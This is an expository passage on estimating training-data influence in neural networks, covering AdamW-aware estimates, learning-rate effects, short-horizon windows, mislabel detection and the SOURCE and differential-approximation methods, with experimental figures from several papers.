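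Influence estimates can be usefully accurate for larger models at realistic learning rates. When Deng and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the AdamW-based estimate had a correlation of 0.734 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 0.842 at 10⁻⁵. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.276 at a peak rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.665 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The Llama runs lasted only 64 steps, fewer than the 100 planned for warm-up.

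### Accounting for AdamW

The SGD formula fails for AdamW because leaving out an example changes both the current step and the running averages of gradients and squared gradients that AdamW uses in every later step.

Deng and colleagues therefore track how a small change in one gradient spreads through the parameters and both averages together. This takes about three times as much computation and working memory as the SGD version. It raised the correlation from 0.372 to 0.734 in the GPT-2 experiment at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and from 0.122 to 0.511 on a small convolutional network at the same rate.

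The gain comes from matching the estimate to the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the small MNIST network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the correlation was 0.707 for the SGD-based estimate and 0.047 for the AdamW-based one.

Hara and colleagues' theorem and Wang and colleagues' bound both assume SGD, so neither would apply to most large models even if its constants were small.

### The number of remaining steps

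Most of the error remaining after this correction came from the linear approximation to the change in parameters, and this error accumulates with every later step. Near the end of training, the AdamW-based estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested, but did much worse for examples from early in the run.

Deng and colleagues did not test learning rates scaled in proportion to 1/√T, but their GPT-2 results allow a rough check of whether this scaling keeps the estimates accurate. With 512 blocks of 256 tokens, training took 48 steps, and the AdamW-based correlation was 0.672 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. With 1,024 blocks, training took 96 steps, and the correlation was 0.327 at the same learning rate and 0.471 at half that rate. The 1/√T rule would give a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the longer run, between the two tested rates, so the correlation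 would probably have been around 0.4.

This suggests that lowering the rate as 1/√T is not enough to preserve accuracy. Even halving the rate, which keeps S the same, was not enough. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the correlation fell much less, from 0.810 to 0.785. The evidence is limited because the longer runs also used twice as much data and the correlations came from only 50 training examples.

Deng and colleagues also derive a score that predicts, without retraining, which estimates are likely to be wrong. For each example, the score adds up the learning rate times the square of the estimated difference between the runs, with adjustments for AdamW. This is close to the error term η_tM‖δ_t‖² in the proofs above. On two MNIST networks, the score's correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. So the form of the error term in the worst-case proofs helps predict real errors,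 even though the bounds are far too large.

They suggest looking only a limited number of steps ahead when choosing training data. In a test on the small MNIST network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³, and 25, the longest they tried, at 10⁻⁴. Across four tasks, short-horizon estimates worked at least as well as estimates traced through a whole run.

A short window can also make wrong labels easier to find. Xu and Wu flipped 25 labels in a small set of handwritten ones and sevens and used influence to find them. With a convolutional network, they found an average of 21.8 flipped labels using estimates over the whole run and 23.6 using estimates for the last pass alone. They also found 21.8 by retraining without each example, so the improvement can't come only from smaller approximation errors. Influence late in training seems to be a better sign of a wrong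 label than influence over the whole run.

### Approximating long runs in segments

A short window is not enough when the influence of early training matters, as it does for a model pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for such cases called SOURCE, which divides training into segments and treats the distributions of gradients and curvature as constant within each one. In the paper's experiments, SOURCE needs six saved copies of the model instead of the one per step that exact unrolling requires.

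A calculation in one direction shows why this saves so much work. Suppose a segment has k steps, a constant learning rate η, curvature h and an average gradient g for the example. If n is the size of the dataset, the segment adds about

(g/(nh))(1 − e^(−ηhk))

to the example's influence, and every later segment multiplies the result by its own e^(−ηhk). If ηhk is large, the expression is close to g/(nh), the classical influence function. If it is small, the expression is close to ηkg/n, the example's direct contribution with no correction for later steps, much as in TracIn.

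Real models have directions of both kinds. With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 contributes g/n, as in the classical formula. A direction of curvature 0.01 contributes 9.5g/n, while the classical formula gives 100g/n, which would be correct only if training in this direction had finished.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by removing groups of training examples and retraining the model several times with different random choices, so they measured the average effect of a removal rather than its effect within one run. SOURCE predicted these averages better than earlier methods on regression, image classification and language tasks, and its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

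In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the step-by-step approach but use second-order approximations to estimate how an example's influence changes between consecutive steps. Their estimates were closer to the results of retraining than earlier methods' estimates were, for the 30 most influential images in each of three image-classification experiments. They also used the method to remove the effect of corrupted examples from a Llama 3.1 8B language model trained on mathematics problems, without retraining it. The corrected model scored within 2.4 percentage points of one retrained without those examples.
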